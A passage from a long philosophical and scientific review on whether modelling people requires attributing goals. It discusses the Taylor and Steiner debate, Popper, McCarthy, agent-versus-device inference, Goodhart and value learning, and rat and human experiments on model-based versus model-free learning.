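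One commenter objected that a theorem-proving program produces true statements about numbers without accepting any norms. Taylor replied that the program can't ask where its axioms came from, while the mathematician who trusts its output follows many norms in checking that it works. Another objection was that cats find their way round furniture without any view of what their eyes are for. One could credit a cat with implicit "oughts", but only in a sense loose enough to apply to a rock too. Taylor answered that cats probably aren't reflective, and that the claim applies only to those who can justify their beliefs to themselves. With this restriction the argument still holds for theorists, but a critic noted that most people seldom reflect on their beliefs either.

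Taylor also had to define "ought," and the definition supports the feedback view. In Taylor's definition, an agent believes it should do something when it has a set point for doing it. Taylor sketched a proof that every reflective, reasonable agent has at least one set point. Such an agent thinks its belief came from a process that works well and that it is an essential part of that process, so it thinks it is doing its own part well. Agents seldom do their part well by accident, so the agent must think it is trying to. Trying to do something means having a set point for it, and a coherent agent that believes it has a set point does have one.

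The critic thought the proof was weakest in its steps from doing well to trying, and from trying to having a set point. For example, nobody has shown that a mind needs set points to read mathematical notation. If the proof does work, Powers would welcome the result, because the theorist's norms would then be the same kind of thing as a thermostat's target. The essay gives some reason to think that theorists follow norms, but it also blurs the distinction between control and agency that the 2019 comment relied on.

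### Models that generate themselves

The argument from generativity needs a closer look, because self-reproduction is cheap. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. The trick also works in English, as in this instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A quine is a set of instructions that, when followed, produces an exact copy of itself, and it does this without wanting anything. A theorem that the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 implies that every general-purpose programming language has programs like this.

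Taylor could fairly reply that a quine isn't a model of people. The requirement is that a model should produce people who go on to produce the model. But this is also easy to satisfy. The "model" could be just a dated list of everything people have published, including an 1868 entry with the full text of Maxwell's *On Governors*. This list generates control theory, and one more entry lets it generate itself, but it doesn't assign agency to anyone. To exclude such lists, the requirement must be that the model produces the theory without being given it beforehand.

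Steiner's first counterexample meets this stricter requirement. If physics is as complete as it seems and chance is set aside, a simulation that started from the position and motion of every particle in 1860 would produce Maxwell, his paper and eventually the people who write simulations. It would do so without anyone putting the paper in or labelling anything in the simulation a "goal".

Taylor agreed that such a simulation would generate itself given enough computing power, but said that no human could use physics to predict that humans will invent physics. This is surely right, since an adult body contains roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms. If someone could update one atom a second by hand, a single step of the calculation for Maxwell's body alone would take about sixteen billion times the age of the universe. A human who wants to predict theorists therefore needs a shortcut, and Taylor thought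 it had to be some notion of agency. Taylor added that an AI might not need it.

Steiner also had a simpler counterexample. Taylor had asked whether someone who modelled a human as a fairly complicated thermostat, perhaps following a flowchart, would ever predict that the human would write a post about humans being thermostats. Steiner wasn't sure of the answer if the flowchart was complicated enough to imitate a neural network. Steiner then proposed a model made of psychological parts that share the work of "wanting" and sometimes conflict. For the woman in the cold room, one part might register discomfort, another keep track of the gas bill, another run her habits and another produce her sentences. The model would predict that she gets up, shuts the window and says she wants to be warmer, but no part of it would contain the information that she wants 20 degrees.

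Taylor replied that a person might manage this for themselves, by using parts of their own brain to imitate the parts in the model, but not for people cleverer than they are. Steiner's example therefore still holds for many people.

The dispute depends on what it means for a model to "assign agency", and Dennett drew a distinction that helps here. He had no doubt that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what people do. He thought it plausible, but far from certain, that the brain contains a matching pattern with a separate state for each belief. If assigning agency only means producing people whose behavior the stance predicts well, then Steiner's parts assign agency, and so does the particle simulation. Even Skinner's theory would assign it if the theory worked, since Dennett allowed that "he wants ice cream" might be shorthand for a long history of reinforcement. In this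 sense the argument's conclusion is true but gives a builder almost no guidance on what to build. The conclusion does give some guidance if assigning agency means having an explicit place for goals, but then the simulation is a counterexample to it, and Steiner's parts would be another if they worked.

### Predicting an invention

The stricter requirement, that a model must produce control theory without having been given it, is very demanding. The philosopher Karl Popper explained why in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), an attack on theories that claim to have found laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, quotes his outline of the argument. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the future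 course of history. He thought the claim about predicting knowledge was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow."

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold an example of Popper's in which two people are talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre applied this only to radically new ideas, since anyone who already knew about birds and machines could predict a flying machine without a new idea.

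Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper wins his argument by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but this doesn't prove that people will learn anything new. In the same way, a professor can't prove that a class won't know some of the answers in an exam by pointing out that nobody can know the answers they don't know. This is a fair objection to Popper's claim to have refuted historicism by logic alone. But the generativity requirement needs only the conditional claim that if someone can spell out a discovery before it happens, they have already made it. A model of Maxwell good enough to produce *On Governors* in 1867 would have given its owner the conditions for a steady engine a year before Maxwell published them.

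This is a problem for Taylor, because models that include goals fail the requirement too. A friend of Maxwell's might have known exactly what he believed, and that he wanted to understand why governors surge, and still have been unable to write down the equations. The friend's model of Maxwell therefore can't generate control theory, which was Taylor's complaint about models based on control theory.

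MacIntyre also argued from mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church had shown that no procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no program could pick out even some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow, because a program can work through all possible proofs in order of length and report any new theorem it reaches. It will never settle every formula, but it only has to settle some. Its forecasts will come true because the program has made the discoveries itself and supplied the proofs.

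Popper's strongest claim was that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A machine that predicts its conclusion by going through its own steps will get the prediction no sooner than the conclusion itself. But a faster machine could get there first, so this limit doesn't prevent an AI from predicting what people will discover, as long as the AI is able to make the same discoveries.

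*After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of MacIntyre's book, notes his view that people can sometimes explain in retrospect what they couldn't have predicted. Nobody could have predicted Harold Black's amplifier from his dislike of distorted telephone calls. Once the amplifier exists, though, it is hard to explain why Black gave up nearly all of its gain unless the account includes what he was trying to do.

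### Predicting a win without the moves

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, was the example when Taylor said that Steiner's parts model would fail for cleverer people. A weak player can't predict Kasparov's moves, because that would require playing as well as he does. But the weak player can confidently predict that Kasparov will beat a randomly chosen opponent. Using the intentional stance, the player can predict the result without the moves, and with far less thinking than Kasparov puts into the game.

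*Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same player to examine what it means to believe that one player is more intelligent than another. Kasparov is playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky can guess their moves only by looking for the best move he can find himself, so in any position he would guess the same move for both players. But because he believes that Kasparov is more intelligent, he expects Kasparov to win.

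A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that coins behave like this too. Nobody can predict a single toss, but in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin there is about a 95 per cent chance that heads will come up between 469 and 531 times, and the coin isn't trying to do anything. The prediction about the coin, though, follows from the chances for a single toss alone. Yudkowsky gives both players the same chances for single moves, so if he used only those he would have to call the game even. He is confident because he knows that both players are trying to win and that Kasparov is better at it.

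Even so, he could have got the prediction without any thought of trying. Taylor admitted that statistics would do. Chess organisations rate players from their past results, and if one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula gives 0.99 for a gap of 800 points. It has no term for what the players want, so it would mislead if Kasparov were playing a small child he wanted to encourage, or if the players agreed that the first to lose all their pieces would win. Someone who thinks about Kasparov's goals can adjust their prediction for either change before seeing any results.

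People can predict inventions in the same rough way. An observer in the early 1860s who knew that engineers badly wanted steady engines, and that Maxwell had recently worked out what would keep Saturn's rings stable, could reasonably have bet that somebody would soon make sense of governors. Mises Wire mentions that people foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Vaden Masrani argues against Brett Hall, a follower of Popper, by predicting that Hall will either rebut the post or publicly change his mind. To write a rebuttal, Hall would presumably have to think of something new, but Masrani didn't need to know what it was to make the prediction.

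Such bets are riskier than betting on Kasparov, because an inventor may be attempting something impossible, while a chess player can always win in principle. For some two thousand years, able mathematicians tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. An observer in 1700 who knew how skilled they were and how much they wanted it, but didn't know the relevant geometry, might well have predicted that they would succeed. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that the construction is impossible.

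### What carries over to a machine

Much of Taylor's case holds for a human modeller. Humans can't do the physics, so their most practical way to predict roughly what clever people will do in a new situation is to credit them with goals. Taylor also pointed out that people have to think of themselves as controlling what their own mechanism does in order to decide what to do, which is true whether or not they can generate anything. If a physicist tells the woman in the cold room that she will shut the window, she can believe the forecast, but she can't use it to work out whether shutting the window is a good idea.

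However, a modeller doesn't have to build every idea they need for thinking about people into the machine. McRuer and Krendel thought of the pilot as a knowledgeable person with good judgement, but they gave aircraft designers an equation with a gain and a delay. The argument from practice shows that the builders of a simulator have goals, but not that the simulated pilot must have any.

An AI with the Martians' powers could predict what people do, including the discoveries they make, without any concept of a goal. But no real machine has those powers, since simulating 10^27 atoms is hopeless for computers as well as for people. An actual AI needs a shortcut just as humans do, so Taylor's exemption for AI is narrower than it sounds. The shortcut might be beliefs and desires, scattered parts like Steiner's, or something that has no name in human psychology. Experiments are needed to find out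 how far such shortcuts can go toward producing new theory.

If the AI does settle on beliefs and desires, it will have to fit them to people who reason imperfectly. Dennett's method starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards, but he put off the hard cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), an overview for cognitive scientists of a mathematical framework for attributing goals and beliefs, reports that if a system has unlimited powers of thought, an observer can always attribute to it beliefs that change with evidence according to a version of Bayes' rule that takes the system's goals into account. If the system's powers are limited, this sometimes fails, though the paper gives a condition under which it works. So an AI that models the woman as an ideal reasoner who makes a few mistakes may find that no set of beliefs that changes by this rule fits her.

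Another commenter on Steiner's post argued for a richer model because people, unlike thermostats, can examine their own desires and care what they really want, so a good model of their desires must also model their introspection. Steiner mostly agreed, but pointed out that introspection is better at producing talk than a consistent scale of how good each outcome is. For example, the woman may turn the radiator up twice in an evening and still sincerely say that she wants to save money on heating.

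## The view that purpose decides the level

Steiner denied that people are agents on the grounds that what a person seems to want depends on how much detail the description includes. If no single description is the true one, observers should pick whatever level of detail suits their purpose.

### Blocked vents and Doritos

Steiner's 2019 post begins with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor, one set point and one output to the furnace. In an ordinary house, an observer can predict the furnace by saying that the thermostat wants the house to be at the set point. If somebody blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them and behaves as though it wants only the downstairs to be warm.

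The observer can switch to that description, but it will also fail if someone puts a reading lamp under the sensor, because the downstairs will then go cold. Each revision covers more situations and sounds less like a goal. In Steiner's last version, the thermostat wants to increase its output signal whenever the input voltage is lower than the voltage from the dial. The word "wants" adds nothing to this version, so the observer may as well use physics.

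Steiner thought people were like this too. In the environment where humans evolved, Steiner would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Given Doritos, Steiner eats those instead, so the observer needs a description such as "wants things that taste good". If someone pumped heroin into Steiner's brain, Steiner would start behaving like someone who wants more heroin. An observer can predict this from anatomy and chemistry, but not from Steiner's tastes.

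Steiner inferred that a builder can't simply tell an AI to assume that people are agents and work out their values, because the answer depends on a level of description that the builder hasn't specified. If the Doritos revealed what Steiner had wanted all along, then by the same reasoning the heroin revealed it even better, because the chemical description covers the most situations. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to draw that conclusion.

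One commenter on Steiner's later posts saw no great difficulty in people wanting apples in one environment and Doritos in another, since an AI can check which environment they are in before feeding them. Steiner replied that people don't have tidy preferences even within a single environment, so the same problem remains in each one. Taylor had similarly suggested that, when wants change over time, an AI should do what the person wants now, but accepted that descriptions of wants hold only over a limited range and that this is a serious problem.

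The comparison with a thermostat does understate how much people differ from one. The woman in the cold room would go upstairs and look at the vents, so "she wants to be warm" still predicts her behaviour after a change that makes the same kind of description fail for the thermostat. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's position for readers interested in AI safety, gives his account of the difference. If someone connects a thermostat's mechanism to a water tank or a train, it will regulate the water or the speed just as well, so very little about the mechanism is specific to temperature. A system with richer senses and more ways to act would notice the change and adjust to it. Dennett saw no sharp line between the two kinds of system, but how much change a description survives is still a fact about the system. Some descriptions of a person's goals remain accurate through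 a great deal of change, though none survives every change.

### Many models of one person

Steiner developed the idea in a series of posts called Reducing Goodhart. Goodhart's law says that when people push hard on a measure of what they want, it stops being a good measure. For example, when trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought in, the dolphins hoarded rubbish and tore it into smaller pieces. Many people fear that value learning will fail in the same way. Even if an AI learns something close to a person's true values, it may push the world into states where the small difference matters enormously.

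*Goodhart*, the last post in the series, rejects the assumption that people have true values to miss. Steiner proposed replacing them with many models of the same person, each useful over some range, just as the ideal gas law is useful for gases that aren't too dense. Steiner's statement "I like dancing" relies on a model that divides a day into activities, while "I like tasting sugar" relies on a model of sensations that last a few seconds. An AI that used only the second model might keep Steiner at home eating sugar, and the first model shows what is wrong with that. A builder can make this comparison because both models can be inspected, unlike a person's true values.

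The models can disagree wildly about unfamiliar things. Suppose an assistant has ten models of what someone likes to eat. Nine give an unfamiliar meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000. If one of the ten is correct and the assistant has no idea which, it should serve the meal, because the average score is 101.8. Steiner thinks none of the models is correct, and that the disagreement shows the meal is outside the range where the person's preferences mean anything definite. The assistant should therefore give more weight to the pessimistic scores and cook something familiar.

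Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new technologies. In those cases, an assistant can't avoid the unfamiliar and needs another way to choose. Steiner's answer relies on meta-preferences, which include people's preferences about how others should model them.

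Steiner's main example in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* is smoking. Saying that a smoker wants to quit might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her smoking. It might mean that she has certain feelings about smoking and talks about it in certain ways. Or it might mean that, if someone were training a powerful AI to serve her, she would change its code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner thinks that these share a pattern but no essence, and that a meta-preference is therefore just another regularity that an observer finds useful.

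This makes the method circular, because an AI needs a model of people to learn how they want to be modeled. "This is self-referential. I think that's acceptable," Steiner wrote in *Goodhart*, on the grounds that people may want an AI to reason about them in a certain way without a deep justification.

But a circular process can confirm whatever assumption it starts with. Suppose one assistant starts from the smoker's purchases, which are a packet of cigarettes a day and no nicotine patches. It concludes that she is content to smoke and for it to treat her as a smoker. Another assistant starts from what she says. Every Sunday she resolves to quit, so it treats the purchases as lapses. Both can collect evidence for years without revising their conclusions.

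Steiner acknowledged that where a value learner ends up depends on where it starts, and that the builder has to choose the starting point. Even pointing it at humans rather than at the evolutionary process that shaped them is such a choice. In the talk on smoking, Steiner compared a person who follows her meta-preferences to water running downhill. She may settle in a nearby lake, a little more consistent but still herself, or run on to the ocean, where many different people end up alike. Steiner wasn't sure how far to trust the comparison, because people sometimes change themselves in sudden jumps. The circularity is tolerable if most reasonable starting points lead to similar places, but nobody has shown that they do.

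Byrnes also questioned whether Steiner needed to talk about models. He suggested that most of what Steiner said about conflicting models could be said about conflicting preferences. Someone who must choose between killing one person and letting five die has a preference for saving lives that conflicts with a preference against killing. Steiner accepted the rewording but had in mind something like ten thousand overlapping models, most of them nothing like little agents bargaining inside a head.

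Byrnes then distinguished thinking about how an AI will model what a person wants, which is Steiner's subject, from studying the machinery that produces human intelligence and motivation, which is Byrnes's. This distinction limits what Steiner's argument can show. There may be no single right answer to whether the smoker really wants to smoke, but there can be one about how nicotine acts on her brain and what happens there when she resolves to quit. Knowing this would improve an assistant's predictions, but it wouldn't settle whether the assistant should buy her cigarettes.

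### McCarthy's heating

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, held a similar view forty years before Steiner's post. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he distinguished between whether it is legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something and whether it is useful. He considered it legitimate when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought it legitimate to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but admitted that the benefit was modest for a single thermostat.

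McCarthy found a better example in his own house, where the upstairs was too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat that the water was. Neither was mistaken. A controller was trying to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Steiner used a similar fault, the blocked vents, to show the limits of talking about what a system wants. McCarthy found such talk helpful for locating the fault, because it let him separate what the system was trying to do from what was happening in the pipes.

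He thought such descriptions would be useful even to someone with a complete listing of a program. That person might not be able to observe the program's current state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. He illustrated the second problem with the game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. People can build computers out of these cells, so he imagined robots living in the grid. The robots know the physics of their world perfectly and may even know how it began. They still can't calculate the future in time, because a robot could then predict its own next move and do something else.

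McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a robot would need to attribute beliefs and purposes to the others to compete or cooperate with them. If he was right, Dennett's Martians, who predict people from physics alone, could not exist even in a world this simple, at least if they had to live in it.

To explain how a concept can be useful without applying everywhere, McCarthy imagined two ski instructors disagreeing about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. The other says he fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. They can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing, so they don't have to imagine an entire world in which the pupil's knees were bent. McCarthy thought that belief and deliberate action also have their meaning within rough theories of this kind, and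 may seem to vanish when someone tries to define them for every possible state of the world.

McCarthy's view so far is close to Steiner's, but they disagree about how many good descriptions there are. McCarthy compared finding someone's beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Solvers never prove that their solution is unique, but they almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. He expected the same of beliefs. If there were several equally good but radically different accounts of what people believe, we would keep finding ambiguities about our acquaintances that nothing could resolve.

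He has a point about most of daily life. Few people would doubt that the woman in the cold room believes it is cold. But the smoker's acquaintances may well disagree for years about what she really wants, so the comparison seems to work better for beliefs than for wants. A later section discusses a formal proof that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants.

*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy's notes on the paper that introduced the Martians, adds the suggestion, more useful to builders, that even simple systems can count as intentional. McCarthy thought Dennett required too complete a set of beliefs and desires before treating something as an intentional system, perhaps because Dennett had behaviourists to convince. He compared this to starting the number system at 2 to persuade sceptics that numbers make sense. For him, calling a thermostat intentional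 was like admitting 1 or 2 as numbers, which are dull examples but make the system simpler.

McCarthy also doubted that attributing beliefs always requires attributing goals. A builder could therefore add agency to a model in small amounts. The kitchen robot, for instance, could represent people's resolutions without a theory of why people make them.

### Agents against devices

Others have tried to turn the choice of description into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways to describe a system from its behaviour alone. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output after each history of inputs and outputs. An agent is a goal together with a planner, which usually picks the best action for that goal and sometimes makes a mistake. The observer starts by treating the two as equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule:

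P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and D is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

They tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal, while a device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in the square ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. On another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the shortest path was 36. The odds that it was an agent were still higher, at about 98,000 to one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction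 would have got the triangle there even slowly.

In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the modeled agents could have only one goal, the device description was favored by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues let the modeled agents switch goals occasionally, the same moves favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. An observer whose models don't allow people to change their minds may conclude that someone who does so has no goals.

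The method's result for the thermostat also matches Dennett and McCarthy's view. "If the temperature is below the target, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature near the target", so neither description has much advantage. By contrast, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves can play well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead, but describing those reactions takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

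A smaller example shows how the number of people matters. Suppose a building has 20 rooms, and in each room a person can move in one of four directions. Recording one of four directions takes 2 bits, so a table of one person's moves takes 40 bits. Alternatively, the modeller can record which room the person is heading for. Picking one room out of 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, but the modeller also needs a planner that works out the route. Suppose the planner takes 1,000 bits and everyone can share it. For n people, the two models have these lengths:

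tables: 40n  
goals: 1,000 + 4.3n

For one person, the table takes 40 bits and the goal model about 1,004. The table is still shorter for 28 people, by about 1 bit, but the goal model is shorter for 29 or more. For 1,000 people, the goal model takes about 5,300 bits and the table takes 40,000. Whether a table or a goal better describes the same woman therefore depends on how many other people are in the building, even if nothing about her changes. McCarthy anticipated this when he preferred attributions that fit a whole family of machines and remarked that thermostats are more alike in their beliefs than in their mechanisms.

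The saving depends on people going where the planner sends them. Recording an exception takes about 5.9 bits, because the modeller has to specify the room and which of the other three directions the person took. Six exceptions per person use up nearly all of the saving. But if someone locks a door, the modeller changes one map and the planner finds everyone's new route, whereas each person's table has to be corrected separately. A modeller who expects the building to change therefore has reason to use goals even for well under 29 people.

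Counting bits doesn't settle what is really an agent, though, because a planner with a goal is also a program that turns situations into moves, and so counts as a device too. Orseau and colleagues point out that, if only length matters, describing an agent as a device never takes more than the extra length of the planner, which is 1,000 bits here. Penalizing computing time as well would weaken this limit, but then almost anything might look like an agent, because their method doesn't count the time agents spend planning. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. The observer has to choose what to count, because the triangle's moves don't determine it.

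In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further, arguing from problems like these that no measure of goal-directedness is objective and that each shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system. One measure they criticize scores how well a system's choices can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a goal. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze without any, every route is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish searching from wandering. They also argue that the same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry.

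They also tested whether a neural network's goal can be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about people or large AI systems, because the networks were tiny, the tasks were artificial, and other methods might succeed where these classifiers failed.

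An experimenter can deal with some of these cases by intervening. If cheese is put in the maze, a searching mouse will soon behave differently from a wandering one. *Discovering Agents* uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe got wider.

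Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether the intervention test finds an agent can still depend on which variables the experimenter includes. They argue that every usual condition of agency, including where the system ends, also depends on the frame. For example, a person feeling their way with a stick could be counted with or without the stick. They call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it, though they suggest predictive power as one guide. But a choice that depends on a purpose need not be arbitrary. Once the modeller in the 20-room building has decided how many people to cover and how often the doors will change, one description is shorter.

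Two recent papers dispute the idea that the level is entirely up to the observer. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), a living thing's basic goals come from its own organisation, because some of its activities keep it going and others lead to its breakdown. A designer gives a thermostat its target, but nobody has to give the woman a reason to avoid freezing. This argument identifies some of her goals regardless of the observer's interests, but it is much less help in determining whether she wants 18 degrees or 20.

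*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is good evidence that it is one. A thermostat can be explained without this description, as Steiner showed, but explaining people seems to require it for almost every task that involves more than a few familiar situations. Even if no level is the true one, some levels suit far more purposes than others.

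### Whose purpose

If purpose decides the level, some agent has that purpose, so the view does seem to concede Taylor's argument from practice. Steiner could accept this, because builders too use several models of themselves, all vague and fallible, and none has special standing.

Taylor's imagined speaker might still argue that the builder will eventually do one thing and not another, so an AI could take whatever the builder does as what the builder really wanted. Steiner answered with the example of train lines that share a track for several stops and then divide. A passenger who has only travelled the shared stretch has no settled preference for one branch. She will end up on one of them, and somebody can then say it was the one she wanted, but that doesn't help her choose at the junction.

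In the argument from context, Taylor also held that purpose decides the level, since a model is good enough if it achieves its makers' goals. Taylor and Steiner therefore disagree more about how much purpose settles than about whether it matters. Taylor hoped that research in psychology and philosophy could show how people weigh their conflicting wants, and perhaps lead to a fair bargain among them. Steiner expected several acceptable answers to remain.

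A builder's aim of serving someone rules out some levels. An assistant that has to act well by the smoker's own standards needs to represent what she thinks of her smoking, because her opinion of it is part of those standards. A table of her purchases isn't enough, even if it accurately predicts when she will next buy cigarettes.

But not everyone who models people wants to serve them. A crisp manufacturer can also choose a level to suit its purpose, and a model of Steiner as someone who eats whatever is salty and within reach would work very well for it. Steiner might object to this. The view that purpose decides the level gives the manufacturer no reason to heed his objection unless it already cares what he wants.

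## Whether human behaviour goes beyond stimulus and response

The crisp manufacturer models Steiner as someone who eats whatever is salty and within reach, and this model can be tested. Suppose a bad bag of crisps makes Steiner ill at a friend's house. If the sight of crisps simply triggers reaching, Steiner will reach for them at home the next day as usual, at least until the first mouthful. If Steiner reaches for crisps because of an expectation of what eating them will be like, Steiner should stop reaching for them even before tasting one again. Psychologists have run tests like this for about a century, mostly on rats and more recently on people.

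### Learning without reward

In 1930 the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleague Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had been fed all along.

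If food works by strengthening the turns that lead to it, a single meal shouldn't have been enough to teach the rats the maze. They seem to have learned the layout while wandering without a reward, then used it once there was food to reach. Tolman called this latent learning. A stimulus-response theorist can answer that being lifted out of the maze each day was a small reward, which would also explain why the unfed rats improved slightly.

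Tolman also taught rats a winding path to food, then closed it and opened a fan of new paths. According to WVAS (2013), a radio station that retold the study for a general audience, rats that had only learned which movements led to food should have taken paths 9 and 10, the ones most like the old path. But in Tolman's figures the largest group, about 36 per cent, took path 6, which pointed towards the food.

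This suggests a mental map, but there was a lamp near the food, and a feedback controller that keeps a light straight ahead would take path 6 without a map. The detour is therefore stronger evidence against learned movements than against feedback.

Tolman may not have thought he was refuting behaviourism. His 1948 paper on these studies is famous as a turn towards the study of the mind, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reading distorts the paper by interpreting it in light of later psychology.

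### Spoiling the food

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, published by Adams and Dickinson at Cambridge in 1981, reported a cleaner test of how rats that have learned to work for a food behave after that food is paired with illness. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the procedure. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave some of them pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they ate fewer pellets. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets.

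To see what a stimulus-response learner would do, suppose that it keeps one number, s, for how strongly the box makes it press. It changes s only after a press:

s ← s + α(r − s)

Here r is the reward that followed the press and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the rat learns. If each pellet is worth 1, long training brings s close to 1. The rat isn't pressing the lever while it is being made ill, so s doesn't change. When the lever returns, both groups should start pressing at the same rate and then slow down equally, because r is now zero for both. If the experimenters had supplied pellets in the final test, the rats could have learned at the lever that pressing now led to something nasty, and the result would have meant little.

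A planner calculates the value of pressing the lever by multiplying the chance that a press brings a pellet by the pellet's worth. If the chance is 0.1 and the worth falls from 1 to −1, the value of pressing falls from 0.1 to −0.1 before the rat presses again. The rats whose illness had followed the pellets pressed less than the others, as a planner would.

This rules out the learner with a single number, which is roughly the model behind Skinner's account of the rat. It doesn't rule out the broadest kind of stimulus-response model, which maps an animal's whole history to its next act, because the illness is part of that history. It doesn't rule out feedback either. A rat built as Powers proposed might have a target for sugar and press whenever it has too little. If illness lowers the target to zero, the rat no longer has too little sugar, so it stops pressing. The result therefore supports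 Taylor against simple stimulus-response models, but not against feedback models.

Rats are also slower planners than this suggests. Balleine and Dickinson had earlier found that after a single bout of illness, rats kept pressing for sucrose until they had tasted it again. For the 2005 paper, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to get sucrose by doing two things in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They then made half of the rats ill immediately and the other half ill after six hours, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, the rats made ill immediately did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again did less of the first action too. By analogy, Steiner might still drive to the shop for crisps and lose interest only on reaching the shelf.

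### Choosing in two steps

Unlike rats, people can learn a test from instructions. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave 17 people 201 rounds of a gambling game. In each round, a player chose between two symbols. Each symbol had its own coloured screen, which it led to 70 per cent of the time; otherwise it led to the other symbol's screen. On that screen the player chose again and might win money. The chances of winning changed slowly, so players always had something to learn.

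Suppose symbol A usually leads to green and symbol B to pink. A player picks A, lands on pink by bad luck, and wins. A "model-free" learner, which works like the rat with one number, credits A with the win and becomes more likely to pick it again. A "model-based" learner uses its knowledge of how the game works. If it had valued both screens at 0.5 and now values pink at 0.6, then:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53  
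B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The model-based learner therefore switches to B, the symbol it didn't choose, because B is more likely to lead to pink. After a loss on pink, the choices reverse, so the model-free learner moves away from A and the model-based learner stays with it. Both learners make the same choice when A leads to its usual screen.

The players did some of both. Winning made them more likely to repeat their choice, but less so when an unusual screen had come up. When Daw and colleagues fitted a blend of the two learners to each player, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Individuals varied a good deal, and only 10 of the 17 showed the planner's pattern. Other researchers have often found the same mixture, and *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (2018) cites nearly twenty papers that report it.

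*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original game gave players little incentive to plan and that later versions pay more for it, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how much people plan in general. The division into two learners may also be too neat. Daw and colleagues had expected activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region associated with reward, to follow the model-free learner alone, but it followed both, in proportions that matched each player's choices.

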